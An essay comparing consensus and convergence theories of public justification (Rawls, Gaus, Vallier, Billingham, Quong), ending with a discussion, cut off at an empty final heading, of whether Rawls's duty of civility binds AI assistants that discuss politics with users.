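# Consensus and convergence in public justification: may an AI assistant argue politics from the user's own premises?

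## What do consensus and convergence views of public justification say?

Public justification is the idea in liberal political philosophy that a state may rightly impose a coercive law only if each person the law binds has sufficient reason to accept it. On this view, majority support is not enough, and neither is an argument that the law's supporters believe to be true. The idea has roots in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and it took its modern form in the early 1990s, above all in John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*.

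Defenders of public justification disagree about which reasons count. Consensus theorists, who follow Rawls, accept only reasons that all citizens can share or at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists, led by Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, let a law rest on different reasons for different people, including religious ones. The disagreement was originally about legislators, judges and voters, but it now also bears on AI assistants. A chatbot that discusses a tax with a Catholic and then with a utilitarian can give both the same reasons, or give each reasons from their own outlook.

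### One law for people who disagree

Where nobody suppresses opinion, people go on disagreeing about God, the good life and the foundations of morality. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, took this to be the normal result of free institutions. He used the term "comprehensive doctrines" for religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of life, such as Catholicism and utilitarianism (the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible). He called the lasting presence of many reasonable but conflicting doctrines "reasonable pluralism". Prejudice and selfishness explain some of the conflict, and Rawls attributed the rest to the "burdens of judgment". Jonathan Quong's list of these burdens in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* includes complex and conflicting evidence, concepts with vague boundaries, and the way each person's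 life experience affects how they weigh considerations.

The state nevertheless enforces one tax code and one criminal law on all these people. Charles Larmore, whose view Quong treats as a common starting point, held that respect for persons requires coercive principles to be as justifiable to the person coerced as to those who impose them. Other writers start from civic friendship or from justice. All of these writers seek a standard between requiring everyone's actual consent, which would let one obstinate person block any law, and requiring only truth, which would let any party that felt sure of its doctrine impose it.

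Vallier put such a standard into a formula, the Public Justification Principle, in his book *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014), which the Oxford political theorist Paul Billingham discusses at length (Billingham, in *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*). Lightly reworded, it runs:

> A coercive law L is justified only if every member i of the public P has sufficient reason Rᵢ for endorsing L.

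L stands for the law, though theorists differ over how much to test at once. Rawls tested only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as basic rights and the distribution of income and wealth. Quong tests every law. Gaus tests laws one at a time unless they interact strongly, so a smoking ban and a corn subsidy each need their own justification. P is the public, and "every member i" means that a good reason for some people cannot make up for the lack of one for others. But few theorists count everyone's objections. Rawls's public consists of reasonable citizens, people ready to offer fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do, so someone who wants murder to be legal has no veto.

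A person can "have" a reason that nobody has put to her and that she has not noticed herself, so the principle can be satisfied without any debate. Her reason is "sufficient" if it supports the law and no other reason is strong enough to defeat it, meaning to cancel her justification for accepting the law. Billingham follows Gaus in holding that a person has sufficient reason to endorse a law if, by her own standards, it is better than having no law on the subject. The test would be hopeless if a law had to be everyone's favourite. The words "only if" make the principle a necessary condition and leave room for others, such as democratic enactment. Vallier uses the stronger "if and only if" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, but the disagreement between consensus and convergence views does not depend on this difference.

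Consensus and convergence views differ on whether the reason Rᵢ may vary from one person to the next. Fred D'Agostino is credited with drawing the distinction in *Free Public Reason* (1996), though Quong also cites a 1987 article by Thomas Nagel on the point. Zhang (2018), in *Public reason secularism*, restates D'Agostino's contrast with two citizens, A and B. In a consensus justification, A and B support a law for the same reason, or set of reasons, R. In a convergence justification, A supports it for one reason, Rₐ, and B for another, R_b. Vallier compares convergence to a trade of apples for bananas, in which each party ends up better off by his own reckoning and neither needs to share the other's taste or even know about it.

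Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, describes three people who each support a proposed law paying an income to the long-term unemployed, but for different reasons. The first follows the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who adapted from John Locke the condition that people may take unowned things for themselves only if this leaves nobody worse off than before anyone owned anything. She thinks that without the payments the long-term unemployed would be worse off than that. The second is a Rawlsian, who supports the law because of Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. The third is a Christian, who supports it because the Bible commands help for the poor, in Deuteronomy 14–15 and Isaiah 58.

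### The duty of civility and the proviso

Rawls objected to the Christian's reason because many citizens reject the religion it rests on, and he treated secular moral philosophies the same way because many citizens reject those too. He wanted politics to use public reason, which is reasoning from values that people share as citizens, such as equal basic liberties, equality of opportunity and the general welfare. He did not expect everyone to order these values alike, so he allowed a family of political conceptions of justice. Each conception lists certain basic rights and liberties, gives them special priority, and includes measures to ensure that all citizens have adequate means to use them. He thought Catholic ideas of the common good and solidarity could also belong to this family when their holders express them in terms of political values.

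From this he derived a duty of civility. When constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake, judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office should explain their positions in terms of the political conception they find most reasonable. Ordinary citizens fulfill the duty by asking themselves what laws they would enact as legislators, and by holding officials to the same standard. The duty is moral rather than legal, because a legal duty would be incompatible with free speech. It does not apply to what Rawls called the background culture of churches, universities and clubs.

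Rawls came to think that the duty need not keep religion out of political speech altogether. His proviso lets anyone bring a comprehensive doctrine into political debate at any time, as long as they give proper public reasons in due course and those reasons are sufficient to support whatever the doctrine was meant to support. A politician may defend a welfare bill with the parable of the Good Samaritan, but must at some point also defend it in terms of political values. Rawls thought that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had met this condition, despite the religion in their speeches, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He left the questions of when public reasons are due and who must give them to be worked out in practice.

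Convergence theorists don't need the proviso. If the Christian's reading of Deuteronomy can itself help justify the safety net to her, she doesn't have to offer shared reasons for it later.

### Three standards for reasons

Vallier distinguished the possible meanings of "shared" by separating reasons from evaluative standards. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something. An evaluative standard is a norm, such as a rule of evidence or inference or a moral principle, that people use to judge whether someone is justified in holding a reason. Citizens may share both, only the standards, or neither.

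| | Unshared standards | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Unshared reasons** | Intelligible | Accessible |
| **Shared reasons** | (no defenders) | Shareable |

A shareable reason is one that counts for every citizen by standards they all hold. A plausible example is that lead in drinking water harms children. Once people have the facts, practically everyone has this reason to want the lead removed.

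A reason is accessible if others can see that common standards justify it for the person who holds it, even if they do not adopt it. Vallier gives the example of climate scientists, who agree on scientific method but disagree about particular models. A policy argument based on one of these models can therefore be accessible to people who doubt the model.

Intelligibility is a weaker requirement still. Others need only see that a reason is justified for its holder by the holder's own standards. In Billingham's example, Charles accepts the authority of the Torah and concludes that he should not eat pork. Deborah does not accept the Torah's authority and sees nothing wrong with eating pork, but she can follow how Charles gets from his beliefs to his conclusion and grant that he has a reason she lacks.

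The fourth cell is empty because people agree on standards more readily than on reasons, and because without common standards it is hard to tell whether two people hold the same reason.

Accessibility is the hardest of the three to define. Badano and Bonotti (2020), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, count a reason as accessible when its holder has applied the common standards without gross error. Their examples of gross error are ignoring a counterexample to one's own generalisation, mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one, and giving almost no weight to an important shared value, as some arguments about abortion do with women's reproductive freedom. Badano and Bonotti also recognise that the agreement on standards has to stay fairly abstract. Citizens might agree on a list of values, a rough order of priority among them, or exact trade-offs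 between them. If accessibility required agreement on exact trade-offs, citizens with the same facts would have nothing left to disagree about, and accessibility would be no different from shareability.

The convergence view's intelligibility requirement is less permissive than it may sound. It only determines which reasons may enter into a justification, and a law must still have sufficient reasons behind it for each person. Rawls illustrated why understanding someone's reasons is not enough with the case of Michael Servetus, the theologian put to death for heresy in Calvin's Geneva, who could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. The convergence view does not permit the burning, because Servetus had no sufficient reason for his own execution.

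Badano and Bonotti place Micah Schwartzman, James Bohman and Henry Richardson with shareability, Robert Audi with accessibility, and Gaus and Vallier with intelligibility. Rawls is harder to place. In one passage he seemed to look forward to every reasonable doctrine endorsing a single conception of justice, which leans towards shareability. Elsewhere he described stand-offs between reasonable citizens, resolved by a vote, as the normal case. Badano and Bonotti give more weight to the stand-offs and count him as an accessibility theorist. That seems right, because Rawls left so much room for different rankings of the same values. Accessibility and shareability are both consensus views. Consensus has been the majority position throughout the debate, as Vallier conceded in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010) while arguing against it.

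Quong divides the consensus side differently, into strong and weak. Under strong consensus, everyone must accept the law for the same reason. Habermas may have held this, since he wrote that agreement "must rest on identical reasons". Under weak consensus, people may accept a law for different reasons, as long as everyone regards all of those reasons as valid and as a plausible basis for the law. Suppose Albert supports a law because it promotes equality of opportunity, and Betty supports it because it protects freedom of religion. Each also cares about the other's value and can see how the other's argument might run. Their agreement meets the weak standard but not the strong one. Quong, Stephen Macedo, Lori Watson and Christie Hartley defend weak consensus, and Quong reads Rawls as holding it too.

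These labels do not match the table exactly. *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) describes Quong's model as admitting only public reasons and also requiring shared evaluative standards. Vallier lists Watson and Hartley under shareability. Much of the confusion arises because "sharing a reason" can mean two things. Albert and Betty share their reasons in the sense that each consideration has some weight for both of them, but the same consideration does not decide the matter for both.

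### How far to correct a person's beliefs

A person can have a reason without noticing it, so theorists need a way to work out which reasons she has. They start from her belief-value set, which is everything she believes, wants, values and plans. If they took the set exactly as it stands, a good law could be defeated, or a bad one supported, because people were confused, lazy or misled by a false rumour. At the other extreme, radical idealisation assumes that she has full information and reasons flawlessly. But this idealised person may differ so much from the real one that the real one has no reason to care what the idealised person would accept.

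Moderate idealisation, which lies in between, means asking what a person would have reason to accept after correcting only obvious errors and adding only easily found information. Gaus's benchmark is what she would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from her own commitments.

Gaus introduced the term "open justification" in *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996) for beliefs that would survive sustained criticism and new information. In Vallier's version, a conclusion is openly justified to a person if it follows from their present beliefs and values once they have adequate information, reason adequately and hold a reasonably coherent set of beliefs. The conclusion need not be true. Billingham points out that Aristotle was justified in thinking that the sun went round the earth, because he reasoned well from the evidence he had. Nobody today could be openly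 justified in thinking so, since the evidence against it is easy to find.

The safety net example shows what kinds of correction the method allows. If the Christian supports the scheme because she has heard that it will reach the poorest families, and a quick look at the bill shows that it excludes them, she no longer has that reason. But no one may discount her belief in the authority of scripture on the ground that it is false, because the law has to be justified to her as someone who holds that belief. The Nozickian's reason is more open to correction, because it rests on a factual comparison between today's unemployed and people in a world without property. Nozick did not expect a free market to breach his condition, as he wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If the available facts support his view, the Nozickian has no reason of this kind for the safety net, even if she thinks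 she does.

Billingham admits that the terms "easily found" information and "obvious" errors are ambiguous, but says that the details do not affect his argument. They would matter a good deal to anyone who had to apply the test to the Nozickian. Nicholas Wolterstorff objects, more basically, that it is patronising to coerce a person based on what an idealised version of her would accept.

The two camps also disagree about who idealises most. Vallier thinks that consensus theorists favour radical idealisation. Billingham doubts this, and reads most of them as correcting people's factual beliefs and reasoning only moderately while idealising their values much more heavily. Rawls, for instance, counts citizens as reasonable only if they already accept that they are free and equal members of a fair system of cooperation, which makes consensus among them easier to reach.

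### The safety net under each view

On the convergence view, the law is publicly justified, at least in a society of these three people and if the Nozickian's comparison holds up. Each has a sufficient reason for the law, each can see that the others have one, and nobody has a defeater. It makes no difference that the Rawlsian thinks Deuteronomy has no authority, though Quong doubts that the Rawlsian can then sincerely call the law justified to the Christian.

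On the strong consensus view, the three reasons fail to justify the law because people don't share them. The law might still be justified, but only by a further argument that persuades everyone in the same way.

Rawls treats income distribution as a matter of basic justice, so public reason applies. The Christian may cite Isaiah under the proviso, but the justification has to come from public reasons. The Nozickian's reason is secular but probably isn't a public reason either, since it comes from a theory of property that many reasonable citizens reject. The Rawlsian's appeal to the difference principle may fail too. Rawls introduced the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which he later said had presented his theory as a comprehensive liberal doctrine. To count as a public reason, the principle has to come from ideas of fair cooperation that citizens already share.

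A consensus view can still support the safety net. Every political conception in Rawls's family includes measures to give all citizens adequate means to use their freedoms, and an income for people who cannot find work is an obvious candidate. A consensus theorist could give all three supporters that argument in the same words. So the two camps may well agree about this law and differ only over what justifies it.

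The two views give different results when the case changes. If no good argument from shared values supports a law, but a Nozickian, a Rawlsian and a Christian each have a private reason to want it, convergence theorists can approve it and consensus theorists cannot. The views also disagree about the safety net if we add a fourth citizen, modelled on Belinda in another of Billingham's examples. She values both equality and freedom of choice, as the others do, but gives freedom more weight, and she judges the safety net and its taxes to be worse than no safety net. Quong holds that the law can still be legitimate, because Belinda accepts the values behind it and disputes only their weight. He calls this a justificatory disagreement, as opposed to a foundational one, in which the parties have no common premises to argue from. Billingham holds that she has conclusive reason to reject the law,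 so the state may not impose it on her. Convergence always admits more reasons than consensus does, but it may admit more laws or fewer, depending on what the members of the society believe.

### Rawls's two stages

Both camps can cite Rawls, because he used shared reasons at one stage of his theory and unshared ones at another. He first argued for a freestanding political conception of justice, using ideas from the public culture of a democracy and without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. He then asked whether citizens could each fit that conception into their own doctrines. A believer might say that the liberties it protects are limits God sets on what people may do to one another, while a secular liberal would support them on other grounds. Rawls called the result an overlapping consensus if all the reasonable doctrines support the conception, each for its own reasons, and this looks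 a good deal like convergence.

Vallier accordingly reads Rawls as having combined the two models. Quong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the second stage only an indirect role. Citizens take account of the fact that an overlapping consensus exists, but they do not look into the contents of one another's doctrines, and those contents play no part in public justification. The 1997 article supports Quong's reading. Rawls wrote there that "giving justifications to particular persons and groups here and there" until everyone is covered does not supply the shareable basis he wanted. He let people support only the conception of justice as a whole for their own separate reasons. Particular laws on fundamental questions then had to be justified by drawing on that conception. Defending a safety net with scripture to one voter and with Nozick to the next would not meet that requirement.

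Most later writers have kept only one of the two stages. Quong builds on the freestanding argument and Gaus on the overlapping consensus. Vallier and Ryan Muldoon (2021) distinguish two research projects, one concerned with making liberal ideals cohere and the other with what diverse people can agree to live under. Watson, reviewing Vallier's book in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also suspects that the camps are answering different questions. She argues that Rawls treats citizens as co-sovereigns who owe one another reasons for the power they exercise together, while Vallier treats them mainly as subjects to whom the authorities must justify what they impose. This contrast may be too sharp, since Billingham defends convergence from a premise that many consensus theorists share, that free and equal citizens owe one another respect.

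## Why do they disagree about religious and other unshared reasons?

Most writers in both camps hold that a state respects its citizens only if it can justify its coercion to them. They disagree about whether a reason that only some citizens can accept, such as a command of scripture, can be part of that justification.

Convergence theorists think the case for excluding religious and other unshared reasons rests partly on a logical mistake. The Public Justification Principle requires that each citizen have a sufficient reason to accept the law (∀i ∃R). The consensus view makes the stronger demand that some reason, or stock of reasons, be good for every citizen (∃R ∀i). The stronger claim does not follow from the weaker, just as everyone's having a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Billingham therefore calls it a fallacy to infer from the principle alone that religious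 reasons cannot justify laws. Consensus theorists can accept this and still insist on shared reasons, but they need a further premise, which they have looked for in respect, sincerity, social unity and political autonomy.

### Respect for people as they are

Like Rawls, Gaus started from the fact that people who reason well still disagree. In *On the Ins and Outs of Public Reason* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he set aside the theory that fully rational people must agree, because its conclusion follows from its own definitions of rationality and reasons. He pointed to Richard Arneson, Eric Mack and Peter Boettke, three experts who disagreed about the matters under discussion.

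If that is right, a justification has to start from what the coerced person believes. William Galston thought we respect others by offering them "what we take to be our true and best reasons". Billingham objects that the person may reject those reasons or be unable to follow them. He thinks Quong, who worries about sincerity, makes the opposite mistake by counting only reasons that both parties accept, which leaves out the reason the Christian finds in Isaiah to support the safety net.

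Quong also has a different public in mind. Like Rawls, he considers only an imagined group of citizens who already accept the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal people. "Reasonable pluralism" then means the variety of doctrines that such citizens would hold, which is narrower than the variety in any existing country. Basing these citizens' common life on reasons they can all accept looks like a good way to respect their differences. Vallier complains that this settles the interesting questions by definition, and Billingham agrees. Several consensus theorists make acceptance of the consensus view itself a condition of being reasonable, so a believer who rejects it falls outside the group to whom the state owes a justification.

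The complaint is serious if public justification is meant for the people who actually live under a government, but it has less force if the aim is only to work out what committed liberals owe one another. Billingham's position here is close to Watson's, and he treats the two views as rival liberal theories. This helps explain why appeals to respect have not settled the disagreement.

### Restraint and integrity

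The consensus view has traditionally come with a duty of restraint, the best-known version being Rawls's duty of civility. Under this duty, citizens should not support a law for which they have only religious reasons. Nicholas Wolterstorff and other critics object that this damages the integrity of religious citizens. Someone who helps the poor out of obedience to God has to set that conviction aside when she decides how to vote on a welfare bill, although it governs the rest of her life. The critics also consider the duty unfair because it burdens secular citizens less. Vallier argues that a requirement of shared reasons discriminates against many communities of faith and threatens religious exemptions.

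As Watson explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallier turned these complaints into a test of how well each account of justifying reasons respects personal integrity and reasonable pluralism. Vallier holds that intelligibility does better than accessibility or shareability on both counts, because it lets people act politically on more of what they believe.

Billingham doubts that the integrity and fairness objections can decide the issue. Every political arrangement compromises somebody's integrity to some extent, and some kinds of integrity, such as a thief's, deserve no protection. A rule can also burden people unequally without being unfair. Vallier's more careful version of the integrity objection depends on Paul Weithman's empirical claim that many people become full participants in civic life only through churches and religious advocacy. A consensus theorist can answer that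 a well-ordered society would give them other ways to participate. Billingham calls the result a stalemate, because people who already accept the consensus view think its burdens are worth bearing, and those who find them unbearable were mostly not attracted to the view in the first place.

Consensus theorists can also avoid imposing much of this burden on religious citizens. Cécile Laborde and Richard North apply the duty of restraint only to officials, partly because an ordinary citizen has so little effect on which laws pass. Vallier needs the same argument, because without it his view would seem to forbid citizens to support any law they believe someone else has good reason to reject, which could be a stricter duty than Rawls's. The integrity objection is therefore a good reason to leave ordinary citizens free to argue and vote on religious grounds. It is a much weaker reason to think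 that religious grounds can justify a law, since either camp can grant that freedom.

### Religious reasons that defeat laws

A citizen can have religious reasons to reject a law as well as to support one. Rawlsians usually treat the two alike, so a religious reason can neither justify a law nor block it. Vallier calls such views "symmetrical and consensual", according to *Political Liberalism and Public Reason*, a critical analysis of his model. In 2009 Gaus and Vallier gave the name "error of symmetry" to the refusal to let religious reasons block a law.

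Convergence theorists think it is an error to exclude religious reasons because the Public Justification Principle is asymmetric. It requires every citizen to have a sufficient reason for a law, so one citizen without such a reason is enough to defeat it. Scripture cannot give an atheist a sufficient reason to accept a law, but a believer's religion may leave her without one. Suppose a bill requires slaughterhouses to stun every animal before killing it. An observant Jew who believes that religious law forbids this has a reason to reject the bill that her secular neighbours lack. She can object without asking them to keep kosher, since she asks only that they not use the law against her on grounds that are too weak by her own standards.

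Billingham imagines a citizen, Erica, to whom a law seems just when she judges it only by her political conception of justice, but whose comprehensive doctrine gives her decisive reason to reject it. A consensus theorist would set the doctrine aside and tell her that shared values justify the law to her. Billingham finds this disrespectful, because the law is not justified to her when all her beliefs are considered, and she is using her doctrine only to explain why she herself should not face coercion.

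Rawlsians worry that someone in Erica's position could block a law that justice requires. Exemptions can sometimes address this worry, and Vallier expects his view to produce many more exemptions than the consensus view. He also argues that his view supports publicly funded school vouchers, so that religious parents need not fight over the curriculum. But exemptions suit some laws better than others. Parliament can exempt kosher slaughter and keep the rest of the bill, whereas a limit on factory smoke does little for the people downwind if the factory owner is exempt.

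Billingham calls convergence a double-edged sword for believers. It lets them defeat laws with their own reasons, but they may not gain overall, because everyone else can do the same. A law that a church favours might pass under the consensus view, because good accessible arguments support it, and fail under the convergence view, because some unbeliever has sufficient reason to reject it. Believers may also reject the theory on theological grounds, for instance because they think God charges rulers with doing justice whether or not every subject has reason to accept the result.

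### Shared values, different weights

Defeaters need not be religious. Belinda rejected the safety net because of the weight she gives to freedom of choice. In Billingham's original example, her opponent Anthony shares her values but gives equality enough weight to favour a law that restricts choice.

In what Quong calls a foundational disagreement, a law's supporters rely on a particular view of the good life, such as a religious one, and in effect offer their opponents no reason. Anthony and Belinda have only a justificatory disagreement, because he appeals to values she also holds and she can see that his way of balancing them is reasonable. Quong thinks this is enough to respect her freedom and equality, and that the state may therefore enact the law.

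Billingham replies with a case in which Charlotte interferes with Donald and cites a value that he accepts but that his other values completely outweigh. She might lock away his cigarettes for the sake of his health, which he cares about, but much less than deciding for himself. Charlotte has engaged with Donald's outlook to some degree, but she has picked out the part that suits her and ignored his conclusion. Billingham thinks the state does the same to Belinda. He therefore adds a "conclusivity requirement", under which each citizen must have sufficient reason to endorse the law, given all her reasons. He considers a compromise that would require every citizen's political conception to support the law, but it would still ignore Erica's objection, which comes from outside her political conception.

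As Andrew Lister describes the difference, Quong requires the reasons behind a decision to be acceptable to everyone, while Billingham requires the decision itself to be. Billingham seems right that it stretches ordinary language to call the law justified *to Belinda*, but that doesn't settle whether the law wrongs her. Charlotte simply overrules Donald, whereas Belinda may have had an equal vote in a decision based only on values she accepts, and people often think it fair to be bound by such a vote even when they lose. The convergence theorist has to explain why such a vote is not enough when the issue is coercion.

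### Making laws together

Weithman appeals to political autonomy to defend shared reasons. Neufeld (2022) explains this ideal through Rousseau, who held that in a legitimate society "subject" and "sovereign" are two names for the same people. Citizens are politically autonomous when they have collectively authorised the laws they live under and those laws rest on reasons acceptable to them.

A convergence justification meets the requirement of acceptable reasons, since each citizen has one. The dispute is about what it takes to authorise a law collectively. Weithman argues that citizens are co-authors of their laws only if they make those laws on common grounds. If the Nozickian, the Rawlsian and the Christian support the safety net for three private reasons, each can accept it, but they have not reached a shared judgement about why they should have it. The argument appeals to people who,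 like Rawls, think citizens hold political power in common.

A convergence theorist can reply that joint action seldom needs common reasons. A couple can buy a house together although one of them wants the garden and the other wants the short commute. The analogy is partly fair, but a law differs from a purchase because judges and officials have to keep applying it to cases nobody foresaw. If its supporters had no purpose in common, it is hard to say what their joint decision implies for a new case. This gives some support to requiring common reasons for laws that need much interpretation, but less for a law that sets a speed limit.

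Kugelberg (2021), in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, focuses instead on the state's relation to each citizen. He argues that a state fails to treat people as equals when it justifies laws with reasons that some of them cannot properly engage with. On his account, a reason is public if each citizen can assess it as justified, whether by standards that everyone shares or by their own.

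His example is assisted dying. Anna, a liberal egalitarian, wants to keep it illegal because she thinks this is the best way to care for the vulnerable. Beatrice, a Christian, wants to allow it for the sake of the vulnerable too, but her concern for them comes from the Bible. Each can weigh the other's argument by her own standards. Clare wants to keep the ban because life is a gift from God and ending it early is a sin. Beatrice can dispute this on its own terms by arguing that the gift comes with exceptions, but Anna can only say that she does not believe in Clare's God. So Clare's reason cannot justify a law to Anna. In a society of only Beatrice and Clare, it could count as a public reason, though Quong would still exclude it.

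This proposal combines the convergence idea that people may use their own standards with the consensus idea that each reason must be accessible to everyone. Kugelberg recognises that its practical effect may be small, because in a diverse society his standard will often admit the same reasons as ordinary accessibility. It does little to help Clare as long as Anna is her fellow citizen.

### Can one dissenter veto any law?

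If Belinda and Erica can each defeat a law, it is natural to ask which laws would be left. Christopher Eberle pressed the point in *Consensus, Convergence, and Religiously Justified Coercion* (2011). On the convergence view, he observed, a single citizen with conclusive reason to reject a law makes it wrong to impose, even if it would be justified without her. David Enoch went further and argued that convergence leads to anarchy. Schultz-Bergin (2021), in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, sets out Enoch's argument in three steps:

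1. Among moderately idealised citizens, everything is controversial.
2. If everything is controversial, nothing can be justified to all of them.
3. So nothing can be justified to all of them.

Gaus's test already answers the second step. It requires only that a law be better than no law, and people who favour different laws may all prefer each of several laws to having none. He took the absence of a law as the baseline because no one is naturally under anyone else's authority. Without a common rule, each person acts on her own judgement, and only a departure from this needs justifying. A citizen's "eligible set" contains every law on a subject that she ranks above having no law on it, and a law is publicly justified if it is in everyone's set.

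Suppose that three citizens rank some possible schemes for the long-term unemployed as follows.

| Rank | Rawlsian | Christian | Belinda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generous payments | Modest payments | Payments to job-seekers |
| 2 | Modest payments | Generous payments | Modest payments |
| 3 | Payments to job-seekers | Payments to job-seekers | Late payments to job-seekers |
| 4 | Late payments to job-seekers | Late payments to job-seekers | No law |
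| 5 | No law | No law | Generous payments |

Belinda's defeater removes the generous scheme, because she would rather have no law. The other three schemes are in everyone's eligible set. Most convergence theorists then drop any option that everyone ranks below some other eligible option. This removes the late payments, because all three citizens would rather job-seekers were paid on time. The two remaining schemes, modest payments and prompt payments to job-seekers, pass the test even though the citizens have three different favourites, and a fair vote can choose between them. But if a strict libertarian joins the group and ranks "no law" first, no scheme passes.

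Schultz-Bergin argues that someone who vetoes a proposal gives up more than it seems. In his example, Aly is a vegan, Barry wants steak, and Chris mainly wants the three of them to eat together. Barry may swear that he will go nowhere but a steakhouse, but he means it only if he would rather eat without his friends than eat with them anywhere else. Chris suggests an Indian restaurant whose menu is about half vegan, so the group no longer has to settle what each of them eats. Schultz-Bergin compares this with private property and basic liberties, which also leave decisions to individuals rather than the group. Almost anyone with plans to pursue has reason to prefer some such system to none, even if it isn't the one she would have designed.

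This answers the charge of anarchy, but a critic may still fear that nothing beyond a minimal state will survive the libertarian's veto. Schultz-Bergin responds by changing what the libertarian has to vote on. The libertarian badly wants the state to protect property. Other citizens would rather have no property law than one that protected the rich and left the poor with nothing. Gaus held that two issues belong together if considering them jointly would change people's rankings and the overall result. On that rule, the libertarian has to compare a package of property rights and some welfare provision with no property law, and she will probably take the package. Schultz-Bergin adds that everyone, libertarians included, needs food and health to act on any plans. He leaves open how much provision this supports and whether the state must supply it.

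He deals with anti-discrimination law by counting social coercion as well as state coercion. Customs that keep a minority out of jobs already coerce its members, who have no sufficient reason to accept them, so a law against such customs may reduce coercion overall. He admits that critics have a good case against versions of convergence that count only state coercion. He also concedes that a coercive policy such as paid parental leave might not be publicly justified if sexual equality were the only possible argument for it and some citizens held traditional views of men and women, but he doubts that it is the only one.

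Bundling has a drawback that Schultz-Bergin's argument does not remove. Most public programmes need taxes, and taxes affect everyone's property, so Gaus's rule could bundle many laws together. The larger the bundle, the more a citizen gives up by rejecting it, and the less protection she has against any one law inside it. Erica could veto a law that her religion condemns if it were considered alone, but she could hardly veto a whole legal order because it includes that law. Convergence theorists want citizens to have a real veto over particular laws without being able to veto the welfare state, and it remains unclear how to divide up the laws to achieve both.

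They also disagree among themselves about how much state welfare the theory would allow. Gaus saw a "classical liberal tilt" in the theory, against heavy redistribution, while Billingham thinks even Gaus's version permits more than Gaus recognised. In *Trust in a Polarized Age* (2021), Vallier argued that libertarians and conservatives, too, have sufficient reason to accept tax-funded insurance against unemployment, illness and disability. But people differ in how much risk they will bear and in what they expect of those able to work, and a compulsory scheme imposes one answer on them all. People may prefer Vallier's scheme to having none and still prefer several other schemes to his.

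Too many laws then qualify as publicly justified. Gaus was willing to let democratic voting or gradual social evolution pick one of them. But luck and bargaining power affect both, and the losers may go along only because having no law would be worse. That looks more like a truce than the moral agreement convergence theorists hoped for.

### Disagreement about the test itself

Steven Wall raises the further problem that people also disagree about public justification itself. Gaus objected to making people live by laws that only someone else's view of morality supports, which he called "moral authoritarianism", because he regarded all moral persons as "equally authoritative interpreters" of morality's demands. Wall asks why the convergence theorist is not guilty of it too when she imposes a law on someone who denies that the law is publicly justified.

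Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, illustrates the problem with three citizens. Andy thinks that any law with a sound justification is legitimate, and he supports a law that he finds in scripture. Becky, a convergence theorist, rejects Andy's law because other people have decisive reasons against it. She favours a law making car owners pay for a device that cuts emissions, since she believes that everyone who looked at the evidence would prefer it to no law. Colin is also a convergence theorist, but he thinks the evidence is disputed enough for some sensible people to doubt that the device is worth the money. He thinks Becky has corrected her fellow citizens' beliefs too much. The state may never enact anything if it waits until people like Andy and Colin agree that a law is publicly justified, but if it goes ahead without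 their agreement, it seems to impose Becky's judgement on them.

Billingham answers that the state should follow the correct account of public justification even when some citizens reject it or disagree about what it permits. The state must respect Andy's and Colin's values when deciding whether they have reason to accept a law, but it need not defer to their opinions about what makes laws legitimate. Andy's religious objections to Becky's emissions law would still count, because convergence theorists, unlike several consensus theorists, do not require people to accept their theory in order to be considered reasonable.

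This saves the theory from contradicting itself, but it does not let the state determine whether Becky or Colin is right about the device. The answer depends on how much evidence and reasoning to attribute to people who have not looked into the matter, and Becky and Colin disagree about this even though they accept the same theory.

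## Do rules for citizens and officials apply to an AI assistant?

Becky and Colin disagree about whether the state may require car owners to buy a device. An AI assistant that discusses the device with them doesn't force anyone to buy it. It doesn't pass laws or vote, and the user can end the conversation. Consensus and convergence theorists both ask when coercive law is legitimate, and neither group had AI assistants in mind. Any rule for an assistant therefore has to come by analogy from the rules for citizens, officials or someone else.

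The analogy between an AI assistant and a citizen fails on the question of membership. Rawls counted a person as a full member of society if they had two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle have both powers without being able to feel anything. But they do not think present systems have these powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. If they are right, today's assistants do not owe anyone civility as citizens do, and any duties concerning their political talk belong to the user, the company that trains the system, and the official or campaign that uses it.

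### The public forum and the background culture

Rawls's duty of civility binds officials and candidates in what he called the "public political forum", and he held judges to the strictest standard there. He emphasised that there are no restrictions in the background culture of churches, universities and clubs. He also exempted newspapers, magazines and television, which he placed between the forum and the background culture. Some of his critics wanted full and open discussion in civil society, and he replied that he wanted it too.

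A private chat with an AI assistant about a tax is much more like a talk with a parish priest than a speech in parliament. If the priest may explain what Catholic social teaching implies for the safety net, it is hard to find anything in Rawls that would stop a chatbot from doing the same. Newspapers are also outside what Rawls calls the public political forum, so this holds even if an assistant is more like a newspaper because it addresses great numbers of strangers.

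The user may still have duties, because people may vote on the basis of what an assistant tells them. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* quoted in First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, Rawls held that public reason also governs how citizens vote when constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake. Suppose a Catholic asks an assistant how she should vote in a referendum on abortion, and it answers only from the catechism. The conversation stays within the background culture, but on Rawls's view she should not rest her vote on that answer alone. It is her duty to find public reasons. Rawls never required priests to include them in sermons, though an adviser who knew she would need them might well mention some.

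### Duties that come with office

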